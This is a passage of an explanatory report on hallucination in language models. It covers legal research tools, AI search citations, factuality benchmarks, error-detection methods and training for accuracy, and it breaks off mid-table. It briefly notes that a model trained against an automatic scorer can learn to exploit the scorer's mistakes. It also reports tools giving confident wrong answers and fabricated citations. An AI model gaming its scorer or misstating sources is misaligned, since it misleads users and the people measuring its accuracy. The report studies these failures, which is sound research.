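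A company that puts a chatbot on its website can also end up paying for the chatbot's errors. Air Canada's chatbot told a customer that he could apply for a bereavement discount after his flight, which contradicted the airline's policy. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In February 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected this argument, found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation, and ordered it to pay him about C$800. Magesh and colleagues cite this finding in the 2025 version of their study as a warning to sellers of legal AI. The chatbot may not have been a language model, since the conversation took place in November 2022 and older kinds of program were still in use. The principle would apply either way, and it gives any business that deploys a chatbot a reason to demand accuracy from the supplier.

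In May 2024 Google began showing AI Overviews, which are language-model summaries, above ordinary search results for users across the United States. One user received advice to put glue in pizza sauce to stop the cheese from sliding off, apparently based on an old Reddit joke. Another overview included advice to eat a small rock every day, which came from the satirical newspaper *The Onion*. Google suffered some embarrassment, while users bore the risk of following bad advice. Google kept the feature but said it had cut back on overviews for nonsensical questions and on the use of satire and forum posts as sources. More citations would not have helped, because these answers were already based on web pages. GopherCite had made the same kind of mistake with Red Bull's slogan two years earlier.

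No court or customer in these five cases made the developer of a language model pay for a false answer. The pressure on developers came from share prices and ridicule, which are powerful but respond mostly to errors that are funny or famous, so a wrong date in an ordinary answer did them no harm.

### What business buyers wanted

Business customers could apply steadier pressure. The best evidence comes from the legal market, since lawyers need accurate sources and can face sanctions for false ones. According to Magesh and colleagues, at least 41 of the 100 largest US law firms had begun using some form of AI by January 2024. In a sample of 384 firms, 35% were working with at least one supplier of generative AI.

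The suppliers' promises are a good guide to what these firms wanted. LexisNexis, one of the two companies that dominate legal research, advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Its rival Thomson Reuters, which owns the Westlaw database, wrote that it avoided hallucinations by relying on trusted content. Casetext, a smaller company that had built research tools on OpenAI's GPT-4, claimed that its assistant did not make up facts. Thomson Reuters bought Casetext for $650 million.

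Buyers had trouble checking such promises. *AI on Trial* (2024), from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, reports that the law firm Paul Weiss tested one product for nearly a year and a half but developed no hard metrics, because reviewing the output took so much work. LexisNexis's terms of service also prohibited automated queries, so anyone testing its product had to type in the questions by hand. Sellers can gain nearly as much by claiming accuracy as by delivering it when buyers want it but can't measure it.

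Buyers did not insist on perfection either. Thomson Reuters reported that its customers had been extremely positive about the tool before launch, even when they found inaccuracies themselves, because it saved them hours. The company was selling the tool, but its claim is plausible, since a lawyer who intends to read the cited cases anyway can tolerate some errors in the summary.

Contracts between AI companies and news publishers seem to have been just as lenient about errors. *Time* magazine had agreements with both OpenAI and the search start-up Perplexity. Its chief operating officer, Mark Howard, said the companies intended to represent its articles accurately but had not committed to being 100% accurate, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*. Publishers supply content to AI companies rather than buy from them, but they had a direct interest in accurate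 citations.

### One question through a search-connected chatbot

In their products, companies responded mainly by connecting chatbots to search, as the WebGPT research project had done in 2021. Perplexity launched a search-based answer service in December 2022, and Microsoft added a chatbot to its Bing search engine in February 2023. OpenAI gave paying ChatGPT users a browsing tool in 2023 and launched ChatGPT search in October 2024. Google sold developers a service, called grounding, that connects its Gemini models to Google Search. In January 2025 Anthropic added a feature that makes its Claude models cite passages from documents a customer supplies.

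Companies added web search only partly because of false statements. Search also keeps answers up to date, and Microsoft wanted some of Google's search business. Microsoft released Bing's chatbot the day before Alphabet's shares fell, so that loss can't have prompted the release. Companies would very likely have added search even if nobody had mocked their chatbots' mistakes.

The companies publish few details of their systems, and designs differ, but most follow roughly the same steps. Suppose a user asks which standard US courts apply when they review restrictions on abortion. The Supreme Court set the "undue burden" standard in *Casey* in 1992. It overruled *Casey* in *Dobbs* in 2022, and federal courts now apply a much more lenient test called rational basis review.

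1. **Deciding to search.** The system judges whether the model can answer from memory. A question about current law should trigger a search. If the system decides against one, the later steps never happen.
2. **Writing queries.** The model turns the question into search terms, such as "abortion restrictions standard of review after Dobbs". Terms built around "undue burden" would bring up many older pages.
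3. **Selecting passages.** The search engine returns a list of pages. Software cuts them into passages and keeps those that best match the question, since a model can read only so much at once. Matching usually measures similarity of content, so an outdated page can score as well as a current one.
4. **Answering.** The model reads the question and the passages together and writes a reply. It can still draw on memory, and Magesh and colleagues warn that it may follow its training text over the passages when the two conflict.
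5. **Attaching citations.** Some models write their citations along with the answer. Other systems write the answer first and look for matching sources afterwards, which Magesh and colleagues suspect Westlaw's tool of doing. Anthropic's feature divides the supplied documents into sentences and has the model point to them, so the quoted words do exist in the source.
6. **Checking.** Software can confirm that a cited page exists, which is cheap. Confirming that the page supports the claim means reading it.

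Two commercial tools failed on almost exactly this question, in different ways. Lexis+ AI, from LexisNexis, cited a real case that no court had overturned, but it gave the old standard because it took its answer from that case's description of *Casey*. Its citation list marked the case with a positive symbol from Shepard's, a LexisNexis service that shows how later courts have treated a decision. Ask Practical Law AI, from Thomson Reuters, found three articles that discussed the reversal of *Casey*, including one with "Overturning of Roe v. Wade" in its title. The tool still answered that the undue burden standard applied.

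The last step is the hardest to do well. The checker in *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) shows what it involves. One language model splits an answer into claims. For each claim, the system runs up to five rounds of searches, fetches the full text of the likeliest sources, including PDFs, and keeps about 1,500 words of the most relevant passages. Another model then decides whether the cited source exists and whether it supports the claim. The checker agreed with human reviewers 88% of the time on whether sources supported the claims. The reviewers needed around ten hours to check about 120 claims.

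Many products left users to check whether the linked pages supported the answers. Microsoft told users that its Copilot search would list the websites it had used so that they could "do further research" on their own (quoted in Plagiarism Today's *AI Search Fails at Citation*, 2025). OpenAI promised "fast, timely answers with links to relevant web sources", according to Library Learning Space (2025). Neither statement commits the company to checking the links itself.

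### How much search helped

Search greatly improved accuracy on short factual questions. GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model in 2024, answered about 38% of SimpleQA correctly without search, while OpenAI's version of the model with search reached 90%. Fan and colleagues report 95.1% for GPT-5-thinking with search. About 3% of the benchmark's entries appear to be faulty, which leaves little room for higher scores.

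Adding search to GPT-4o improved scores on SimpleQA more than switching to a stronger model would have, since even the later o3 got only 54% without the web. But SimpleQA suits search unusually well because every question has one short, undisputed answer.

Fan and colleagues wanted a test that web search would not make so easy. They wrote or collected 950 opening questions about law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. Most of the law questions came from the Stanford study. A second language model generated two follow-up questions in each conversation, and the model under test had to cite sources for its factual claims. A claim counted as a hallucination if the cited source did not exist or did not support it. For programming, the team counted responses that used nonexistent software packages or functions.

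The table shows hallucination rates for two leading models of late 2025, with and without search. The first three rows give the rate as a share of claims, and the fourth gives it as a share of responses.

| Subject | GPT-5.2-thinking, no search | GPT-5.2-thinking, search | Claude Opus 4.5, no search | Claude Opus 4.5, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 33.5% | 35.6% | 44.8% | 33.0% |
| Research questions | 75.3% | 52.6% | 84.0% | 29.6% |
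| Medical guidelines | 74.0% | 48.8% | 85.6% | 29.2% |
| Programming | 32.2% | 15.8% | 25.7% | 29.0% |
| Average | 53.8% | 38.2% | 60.0% | 30.2% |

Each pair compares the same model with and without search, so the difference comes close to isolating the effect of search. Search cut the average hallucination rate by about 30% for GPT-5.2 and by half for Claude. The rate rose slightly in two of the eight comparisons, by amounts small enough to be due to chance. The rates without search are high partly because the test requires citations, which a model without search has to recall from memory.

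For research questions, Fan and colleagues separated citations that were wrong from citations that didn't support the claim. With search, wrong citations fell from 28.1% to 6.4% of claims for GPT-5.2 and from 38.6% to 7.0% for Claude. Unsupported content fell much less for GPT-5.2, from 73.8% to 51.6%, than for Claude, from 83.9% to 29.5%. Claude cited encyclopedias more often, while GPT-5.2 more often cited research papers, many of which the models could not open because they were PDFs. Claude may therefore have done better partly because it chose easier sources.

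Search had nearly solved the problem of invented sources, which had gotten the lawyers in *Mata* into trouble. Users of these models were far more likely to see a real source that did not support the model's claim than an invented one, and that kind of error is harder to spot.

One of the paper's authors thanks Coefficient Giving, a major funder of AI safety research, for financial support. In this case, at least, AI safety funding helped pay for research that measured a weakness in a method companies were already selling.

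### The Stanford test of legal research tools

Magesh and colleagues tested the claim that retrieval had solved hallucination in law. They publicly registered 202 questions on March 22, 2024, before running the test, so that nobody could accuse them of picking questions the tools got wrong. Eighty were general research questions, including some from bar exams. Seventy concerned a particular court or a recent change in the law, thirty asked for simple facts such as who wrote an opinion, and twenty-two contained a false premise.

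The team typed each question into Lexis+ AI, Ask Practical Law AI and, later, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research. For comparison, they put the same questions to GPT-4 without search. Lawyers on the team graded every answer by hand. Another grader independently marked a sample of 48, and the two sets of grades agreed 85% of the time.

An answer counted as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support it. It counted as incomplete if the tool refused or gave a correct answer without citing anything. The table's last column leaves incomplete answers out of the denominator.

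| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, share of complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | about 20% | 62% | just over 17% | about 46% |

All three tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4, but only Lexis+ AI clearly did better on the questions it answered. For the two Thomson Reuters products, much of the advantage came from answering fewer questions. Magesh and colleagues found that the answers these products did give were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's. The comparison also favors the commercial tools because the team had instructed GPT-4 not to hedge unless absolutely necessary.

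Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words and Lexis+ AI's averaged 219, and longer answers have more room for mistakes. If errors occurred independently and at a constant rate per word, lengthening the Lexis answers to 350 words would raise their 21% to about 31%, which would explain less than half of the gap between the two products.

Because the tools listed the documents they had retrieved, the team could make an informed guess at what had gone wrong. One error can have several causes, so the columns don't add up to 100%.

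| Likely cause, share of hallucinated answers | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed to find the best sources | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| Used a source that does not apply | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| Reasoned wrongly from the material | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| Agreed with a user's mistake | 6% | 0% | 3% |

Lexis+ AI was weakest at finding the right documents. When the team asked about notable opinions by a fictional judge, Luther A. Wilgarten, it offered a real case by a different judge, probably because the plaintiff was named William Luther. Westlaw more often found useful documents and misread them. It presented a defendant's statement as a court's ruling, and several of its answers gave the opposite of what a court had decided. It also stated that the Nebraska Supreme Court had reversed a US Supreme Court decision on federal law, which no state court can do.

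Better search would have helped Lexis+ AI most, while Westlaw needed a model that interpreted sources more accurately. A company that buys its language model from OpenAI can do a lot to improve its search but rather less to improve the model.

### The vendors' objections

The first version of the study, in May 2024, covered only Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI. Thomson Reuters objected that the researchers had tested the wrong product. Thomson Reuters' *AI on Trial* explains that Ask Practical Law AI searches a library of guides and checklists, and that the company had designed it to decline questions those guides don't cover. The company sold Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research for questions about cases and statutes.

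Daniel Ho, who co-wrote the study, replied that the team had asked for that product three times without getting access, according to LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024). Thomson Reuters provided access around the time the study came out and predicted positive results. The objection was fair, and in the new test Westlaw's tool gave about twice as many accurate answers as Ask Practical Law AI, but it also hallucinated nearly twice as often.

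LexisNexis complained about the definition of hallucination. Its own analysis suggested a much lower rate, and its product chief, Jeff Pfeifer, stood by the promise of "hallucination-free linked legal citations". Artificial Lawyer's *Stanford GenAI Study Debacle* (2024) reports his explanation that "linked" meant a user could click through to review the source. Magesh and colleagues replied that a tool could meet this standard by answering every question with a link to *Brown v. Board of Education*, the school segregation case.

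Thomson Reuters had also relied on a narrow meaning of "hallucination". One of its executives had claimed that retrieval reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero", but LawNext points out that he was talking about made-up cases and statutes, and he may well have been right about those. By August 2024 the company wanted to drop the word. In *How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?* (2024), Mike Dahn, the head of product management for Westlaw, proposed "errors" or "inaccuracies" instead, because many people take hallucination to mean only fabrication. His point is reasonable, but "hallucination-free" had been a more attractive slogan than "free of fabricated cases" would have been.

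LexisNexis added that the researchers had tested an old version. They finished testing its product in April 2024, and late that month the company released an upgrade that it said fixed many of the problems. The study can't show whether the upgrade fixed them. Greg Lambert, who ran knowledge services at the law firm Jackson Walker, had criticized the study's choice of product, but he told Artificial Lawyer that vendors had over-promised and could no longer use future improvement as an excuse.

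The main dispute was over which questions to ask. *Thomson Reuters Contradicts Stanford GenAI Study* (Artificial Lawyer, 2024) reports that Thomson Reuters said its Westlaw tool was about 90% accurate on the questions its customers actually ask, compared with Stanford's figure of 42%. The company suggested that Stanford's questions included types it rarely or never saw. In its own tests, two lawyers graded each answer and a more senior lawyer settled disagreements.

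Magesh and colleagues conceded that they had made the test challenging and had not tried to estimate the error rate in everyday use. Only the vendors know what lawyers usually ask. But the team was testing whether retrieval had eliminated hallucination, as the advertising implied, and hard questions are a fair way to test an absolute claim. The results by question type also weaken the objection that the test was unrealistic, because the tools were most accurate on questions with a false premise, the most artificial in the set, and less accurate on the kinds lawyers ask in practice.

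Different definitions explain some of the gap between 42% and 90%. Leaving out incomplete answers raises Westlaw's accuracy in the Stanford test to 56%. The rest of the gap could come from easier questions, more lenient grading or both, and outsiders can't tell which without seeing the company's test. The accuracy a typical customer gets is probably between the two figures. Even at 90%, one answer in ten would be wrong in a product whose maker had claimed to avoid hallucinations.

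LexisNexis had disputed the study but soon used it in its marketing. Its *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses* advertised that Lexis+ AI was accurate more than three times as often as the Thomson Reuters product, which at that point meant Ask Practical Law AI. The company evidently thought that accuracy would sell, but it had to rely on academics for evidence because neither company had published a comparable test.

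### The Tow Center's test of AI search citations

The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tested eight consumer AI search tools in February 2025. Its researchers chose ten articles from each of 20 news publishers and copied an excerpt from each article. They used only excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original article among its first three results. They gave every excerpt to all eight tools and asked for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address, making 1,600 queries in total.

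The tools answered more than 60% of the queries incorrectly. Perplexity did best, with 37% wrong, and xAI's Grok 3 did worst, with 94%. ChatGPT named the wrong article in 134 of its 200 answers. It expressed doubt in only 15 of the 200 and never declined to answer. Only Microsoft's Copilot declined more often than it answered.

Invented citations were still common in some products. More than half of the answers from Gemini and Grok 3 included fabricated or broken URLs, and 154 of Grok 3's 200 citations led to error pages. Other tools cited real pages that were not the original. Perplexity Pro sometimes linked to copies of *Texas Tribune* articles on other sites, although Perplexity had a partnership with the newspaper. ChatGPT identified only one of ten excerpts from the *San Francisco Chronicle*, whose owner had a content agreement with OpenAI.

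Few people use a chatbot to trace a quotation, so the 60% error rate may not apply to ordinary questions. The researchers also ran each query only once. Some publishers had blocked the tools' web crawlers, the programs that collect pages, so a tool may have had no legitimate way to find the article. None of this excuses a confident wrong answer, because the tool could have told the user it couldn't find the article. The researchers asked all the companies for comment. Only OpenAI and Microsoft replied, and neither addressed the findings.

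OpenAI's search technology could score 90% on SimpleQA and still misidentify two thirds of the Tow Center's excerpts. A tool can answer a SimpleQA question using any page that contains the fact, and popular facts appear on many pages. The Tow Center's test required one particular page, and the tools seldom indicated that they had not found it.

Perplexity Pro ($20 a month) and Grok 3 ($40 a month) gave more correct answers than the free versions from the same companies. They also gave more wrong answers, because they declined fewer questions.

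## 2023 and 2024: tests of factual accuracy and training to improve it

The lawyers on the Stanford team graded every answer by hand, which is too slow for a developer comparing dozens of versions of a model. In 2023 and 2024 researchers built tests that software could grade. They also found that the automatic scores could help train a model to make fewer errors.

### Counting the claims in a long answer

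A long answer usually contains both true and false statements, so grading the whole answer right or wrong leaves out most of what a developer wants to know. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) found that 40% of the sentences in the biographies ChatGPT wrote combined supported and unsupported information, so they counted individual claims instead.

This short biography is adapted from an example in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023): "Yo-Yo Ma, a classical musician, was born in Paris in 1951. He plays the flute." FActScore grades it in three steps.

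1. Split the text into atomic claims, short statements that each contain one piece of information. Here there are four: Ma is a classical musician, his birthplace is Paris, his birth year is 1951, and he plays the flute.
2. Check each claim against a chosen source, normally Wikipedia. The first two pass. The other two fail, because Ma's birth year is 1955 and he plays the cello.
3. Divide the supported claims by all the claims. The score is 2/4, or 50%.

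A model's FActScore is its average score across the biographies it writes, excluding any it declines to write. Every claim in a biography has equal weight, so naming the wrong instrument lowers the score as much as getting the year wrong.

Min and colleagues first paid freelancers about $4 per biography to check the facts. The freelancers graded three systems on their biographies of the same 183 people.

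| System | Declined to answer | Claims per biography | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 0.5% | 26.3 | 42.5% |
| ChatGPT | 14.2% | 34.7 | 58.3% |
| Perplexity (with web search) | 9.3% | 40.8 | 71.5% |

Accuracy depended heavily on how well known the person was. ChatGPT's score fell from 80% for the most familiar people to 16% for the most obscure. All three systems also made more errors towards the end of a biography than at the start.

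Perplexity could have scored 100% by copying the right Wikipedia page. In a sample of 30 of its errors, a third were simple contradictions of a word or number, such as naming a baseball player Pitcher of the Year when he had won Pitcher of the Week. Its citations did not help readers find the errors, because they appeared on 36.0% of supported sentences and 37.6% of unsupported ones.

The team then automated the checking. Their software retrieves Wikipedia passages for each claim and asks a language model whether the claim is true. With the best settings, which differed from system to system, its overall scores came within two points of the human ones. It was less reliable on single claims, where it made mistakes in opposite directions that cancelled out in the overall scores.

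The automatic version made it cheap to test GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023. GPT-4 had about the same FActScore as ChatGPT, but it declined to answer less often and made 61 claims per biography against ChatGPT's 37. At a similar error rate per claim, a GPT-4 biography would contain about 60% more false claims and 60% more true ones.

FActScore does not measure what an answer leaves out, so a model can raise its score by saying less. Min and colleagues give the example of an accurate biography of Mary I of England that never explains how she returned to the line of succession.

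In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere tried to correct this with LongFact, a set of open-ended prompts on many subjects, and an automatic checker called SAFE. SAFE splits an answer into claims and rewrites each one so that it makes sense alone. A language model then runs Google searches on each claim and decides whether the results support it. The test therefore doesn't rely on Wikipedia, but the accuracy of its verdicts depends on the search results.

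LongFact's score combines precision, the share of an answer's claims that are correct, with the number of correct claims as a percentage of a target the tester chooses. If the target is 40, an answer with 10 claims, all correct, has a precision of 100% but reaches only 25% of the target. Its score is 40%, the harmonic mean of the two, which is an average that stays close to the lower number. An answer with 40 claims, 32 of them correct, gets 80% on both measures and scores 80%. The choice of target matters because someone who wanted a two-line answer would prefer the shorter one.

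### Summaries and short questions

Vectara, a company that sells retrieval software to businesses, has run a public leaderboard for groundedness since 2023. Each model summarizes the same private collection of articles, with instructions to use only the text provided. Vectara's own detection model scores each summary from 0 to 1, and the hallucination rate is the share of completed summaries that score below 0.5.

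Keeping the articles private makes it harder for developers to train on the test. But Vectara also sells the detector used for grading, so it benefits if people trust the detector. Any type of error the detector misses also affects every score on the leaderboard.

OpenAI's SimpleQA, the source of many figures earlier in this report, has 4,326 questions, such as which woman the linguist Bernard Comrie married in 1985. For each question, one person wrote the question and its answer with a link to evidence, and a second person answered it independently. OpenAI kept a question only if the two answers matched and the sources came from at least two websites. It also screened out easy questions, using model answers that came mostly from versions of GPT-4.

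Another language model grades the responses, and a wrong answer counts as incorrect even if it is hedged. One question is which Dutch player scored from open play against Argentina in the 2022 World Cup. The answer is Wout Weghorst, and a response that names him but adds that Virgil van Dijk may have scored too counts as incorrect.

These are some of the scores that Wei and colleagues published at the launch in 2024, without web search:

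| Model | Correct | Incorrect | Not attempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 5.1% | 19.6% | 75.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 8.6% | 90.5% | 0.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9% | 36.1% | 35.0% |
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 60.8% | 1.0% |
| o1-preview | 42.7% | 48.1% | 9.2% |

The two small models, Anthropic's Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, answered similarly few questions correctly. Haiku declined three quarters of the questions, while GPT-4o-mini tried to answer nearly all of them and gave more than four times as many wrong answers. So in 2024 a developer could already remove most of a small model's false answers to hard questions by getting it to abstain, while losing only a few correct ones.

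The models' stated confidence was consistently too high. Asking the same question 100 times gave a better indication of whether an answer was right. For o1-preview, the share of attempts that produced its most common answer roughly matched the chance that this answer was right.

Several tests from this period, and some older ones, no longer distinguish between the best models. In 2024, Wei and colleagues already considered two older question sets, TriviaQA and Natural Questions, too easy. Models with web search can now answer nearly all of SimpleQA correctly, though the test stayed hard for longer for models without it. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) cut the test to 1,000 questions in *SimpleQA Verified* after finding wrong answers, repetition and an uneven mix of topics. The best model on this version in September 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 55.6 out of 100 on a measure that combines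 accuracy on all questions with accuracy on attempted ones.

Vectara replaced its test in late 2025 because the leading models' scores had bunched together at the top. The new version has more than 7,700 articles, up from 1,000. Some are far longer than the old ones, and about half are complex texts such as technical manuals. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, hallucinated in 3.3% of its summaries, the lowest rate. Gemini 3 Pro, which was much more capable in general, hallucinated in 13.6%. A company that chooses a model for summarizing documents by its general reputation could therefore choose poorly.

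The SimpleQA paper left open whether models that do well on short questions also make fewer errors in long answers. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025) tested 16 models by asking the same factual questions separately and as parts of longer requests. The answers were often inconsistent. A model might give Einstein's birth date correctly when asked for it alone but get it wrong in an account of his life. One wrong answer also tended to lead to another. Short-answer scores are therefore only a rough guide to accuracy in long answers.

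### Asking a model the same thing many times

All the tests above need a correct answer or a trusted source. In *SelfCheckGPT*, Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023) looked for a way to spot errors without either. Like Anthropic's researchers in 2022, they took disagreement among a model's answers as a sign that the model was guessing.

SelfCheckGPT uses the model being tested to generate 20 more answers to the same request. A language model then checks whether each of these answers supports each sentence of the first answer. If 17 of the 20 do not support a sentence, it gets a hallucination score of 0.85. The method needs only the text of the answers, so outsiders can use it on a commercial model whose inner workings they cannot see.

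The Cambridge team tested SelfCheckGPT on 238 encyclopedia-style passages by GPT-3, most of them about people. Human graders found errors in 73% of the 1,908 sentences. Random guessing would therefore score 73 out of 100 on a standard measure of detection (the area under the precision-recall curve). SelfCheckGPT scored 93, and the best method based on the probabilities GPT-3 assigned to its own words scored 88.

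Picking out the accurate sentences was harder. SelfCheckGPT scored 67 on that task, compared with 27 for guessing. It did better than the alternatives, but a user could not trust every sentence it marked as accurate.

Another problem is the amount of computation the method needs. Checking a passage meant generating 20 more and comparing each sentence with all of them, which came to about 160 comparisons for an average passage of eight sentences. With only four extra passages, the method ranked whole passages almost as well.

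A related method, semantic entropy, measures how widely a model's answers differ in meaning. Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar introduced the idea in 2023, and Farquhar, Gal and others published a fuller version in *Nature* in 2024. The method samples several answers, groups those that mean the same thing, and calculates

H = −Σ *p* ln *p*,

where *p* is the share of answers in each group. Zero means that every answer agrees, and higher values mean more disagreement.

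Suppose a model answers a question about someone's birthplace ten times. Nine answers mean Paris and one means Lyon. The entropy is −(0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or about 0.33. For another person, the model answers Paris four times, Lyon three times, Nice twice and Lille once. The entropy is then about 1.28, which suggests the model is much more likely to be guessing.

Grouping by meaning is essential. If the nine Paris answers were split equally among three wordings ("Paris", "in Paris" and "Paris, France"), counting each wording separately would give an entropy of 1.31 and make the model seem slightly less certain about the first person than about the second.

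Both methods work only on errors that vary from one answer to the next. A model that has learned the superstition about broken mirrors may repeat it every time, and that consistency would count in its favor. The methods are better suited to invented dates and names, a large part of what people complain about, than to popular misconceptions.

### How imitation can teach a model to invent

Detecting errors after the fact is expensive, so researchers also asked why post-training failed to prevent them. In a 2023 talk, John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who later co-wrote the SimpleQA paper, argued that fine-tuning may cause some of them. In this stage, a model learns to imitate answers that people have written. Suppose a labeler looks up where an obscure politician went to college and writes down the answer. If the model learned this fact in pretraining, the example teaches it to use what it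 has learned. Otherwise, the example may teach it to name a college even when it hasn't learned the correct one.

A labeler can also make the opposite mistake by writing "I don't know" about something the model does know, which teaches the model to withhold good answers. Labelers can't see what a model knows, so they can't avoid either mistake just by being careful. Reinforcement learning can avoid this problem because it rewards or penalizes answers that the model itself produces.

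Others besides Schulman had proposed this idea. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) cites several earlier statements of it, including a 2021 Alignment Forum post by Leo Gao. But Gekhman and colleagues found little direct evidence for the idea, so they designed an experiment to test it.

The team, from Google and the Technion in Israel, first had to find out which facts PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, could state correctly. They asked it a large set of factual questions, each with ten different prompts, and recorded its top answer and 16 random samples for each prompt, making 170 answers per question. They classified a fact as unknown if none of these answers was right, which was the case for about 36% of the facts.

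The researchers then fine-tuned copies of the model on equal-sized training sets with different shares of unknown facts, and tested the copies on other questions. The models learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. The unknown facts did almost no harm while the models had learned only a few of them, but accuracy on the test questions fell as training continued and the models learned the rest.

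The relationship was close to a straight line:

test accuracy (%) ≈ 36.9 + 7.3*K* − 8.3*U*,

where *K* and *U* are the known and unknown facts the model has learned, each as a share of the training set. If half the set is unknown, learning all of that half should cost about 4.2 points. In the experiment, accuracy with such a set fell from 43.0% at the best stopping point to 38.8% at the end of training.

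The damage extended to facts the model had known well. Gekhman and colleagues trained one copy of the model only on facts it didn't know. At the best stopping point, that copy correctly answered 96% of the test questions that the original model had reliably got right, but by the end of training it correctly answered only 56%. Training on unknown facts about where places are could also make a model worse at an unrelated task, naming the founders of companies, which suggests that the model was learning a general habit of guessing.

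In another test, the team replaced the answers to the unknown training questions with "I don't know". The table shows the results converted to shares of all test questions.

| Answers to unknown training questions | When training stopped | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | Best point | 43.0% | 57.0% | 0% |
| Correct answers | End | 38.8% | 61.2% | 0% |
| "I don't know" | Best point | 36.3% | 22.4% | 41.3% |
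| "I don't know" | End | 34.4% | 21.2% | 44.4% |

Even at the best stopping point, this change removed about 35 wrong answers per hundred questions and lost about 7 right ones. Stopping at the right time by itself avoided only about 4 wrong answers per hundred.

The experiment supports Schulman's argument but does not show how much of the hallucination in commercial chatbots came from this cause. Results were worst after 50 passes through the training set and best when training stopped after five to ten. Gekhman and colleagues also tested only one model, on short questions. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) notes that research on the subject had concentrated on such questions and usually mixed different kinds of knowledge in training.

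### Training on scores for factual accuracy

If software can score factual accuracy, a developer can use the score as a reward. Tian and colleagues, at Stanford and the University of North Carolina, did this with Llama models small enough for a university to train. For each of 296 people, they had a model write ten biographies. They scored every biography with FActScore and paired each with the other nine, for up to 45 pairs per person. The higher-scoring biography in each pair became the preferred one.

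They trained on these pairs with direct preference optimization, or DPO. DPO turns the scores of two answers into the chance that one is preferred, using the same formula as InstructGPT's reward model, but it needs no separate reward model. An answer's score is β ln(*p*new/*p*old), where *p*old is the probability that the model gave the answer before training, *p*new is the probability during training, and β is a constant that the developer chooses. Suppose β is 1, and training has doubled the probability of A and halved that of B. The formula then gives an 80% chance that A is preferred. Training adjusts the model to raise this chance for the preferred answer in each pair.

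The team also tried scoring biographies without Wikipedia. They turned each claim into a question, had a model answer it 20 times, and used the share of answers that matched the most common one as a confidence score. This score is similar to semantic entropy, and the two worked about equally well as training signals.

For comparison, the team tested inference-time intervention, a method that Kenneth Li and colleagues published in 2023. It changes the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes as it reads text, but not its weights. Researchers record the activations for many true and false statements, find a direction in which the two groups differ, and push the activations toward the true statements whenever the model writes an answer.

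The table gives the average number of right and wrong claims per answer for versions of Llama 2 with 7 billion weights.

| Version | Biographies: right / wrong | Share right | Medical answers: right / wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on sample answers | 12.2 / 5.2 | 70.1% | 11.8 / 6.8 | 63.5% |
| Meta's chat model | 19.0 / 6.4 | 74.8% | 9.6 / 5.5 | 63.6% |
| Inference-time intervention | 18.5 / 5.8 | 76.0% | 11.0 / 4.1 | 73.0% |
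| DPO on the model's confidence | 11.3 / 2.1 | 84.6% | 11.4 / 4.8 | 70.4% |
| DPO on FActScore | 17.1 / 2.0 | 89.5% | 12.5 / 3.5 | 78.3% |

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model to favor the better of two answers. When the better answer was chosen using FActScore, which measures the share of an answer's claims that a reliable source supports, the trained model's share of wrong claims was 58% lower than that of Meta's chat model for biographies and 40% lower for medical answers. This training did not make the model much less informative, unlike most methods that rely on the model declining to answer. Inference-time intervention, which adjusts a model's internal activations as it generates text, also helped, but less.

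A model trained and tested with the same scorer can learn to exploit the scorer's mistakes. The team therefore asked people to check a sample of output from the older Llama 1. By the checkers' count, the share of correct claims in biographies rose from 58% to 85%, so most of the gain was real.

A company would normally apply such training to a finished chat model, where the benefit was smaller. When the team started from Meta's chat model, the share of the model's claims that were correct rose from 74.8% to 83.1% for biographies and from 63.6% to 68.2% for medical answers. The number of wrong medical claims fell only from 5.5 to 5.3 per answer. This suggests that ordinary preference training and training for accuracy interact, and that results from a base model can overstate what a product would gain.

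In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024), at Meta and two universities, studied this interaction. They first had a small Llama 2 model write biographies with access to retrieved documents, which raised its FActScore from 39 to 55. They then used DPO to train another copy of the model to prefer these more accurate biographies to its own, and its FActScore fell from 39 to 24. When they instead trained the model to prefer the more accurate of two biographies it had written itself, its score rose from 39 to 42.

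Schulman's argument would predict this. The better biographies contained facts the model had never learned, so it learned to write as if it had documents to consult.

The FLAME recipe avoids this by treating factual requests separately. A language model first sorts requests into those that call for facts and those that do not, such as a request for a story about a pig who goes to the moon. For the factual ones, the model is fine-tuned on answers it wrote before any fine-tuning, instead of on answers written by people. Training then adds a reward for accuracy to the usual reward for helpfulness. The comparison below used Llama 2 models with 70 billion weights, and a GPT-4 model judged how often each version's answers were better than those of the standard recipe.

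| Version | Preferred to the standard recipe | Right / wrong claims per biography | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|
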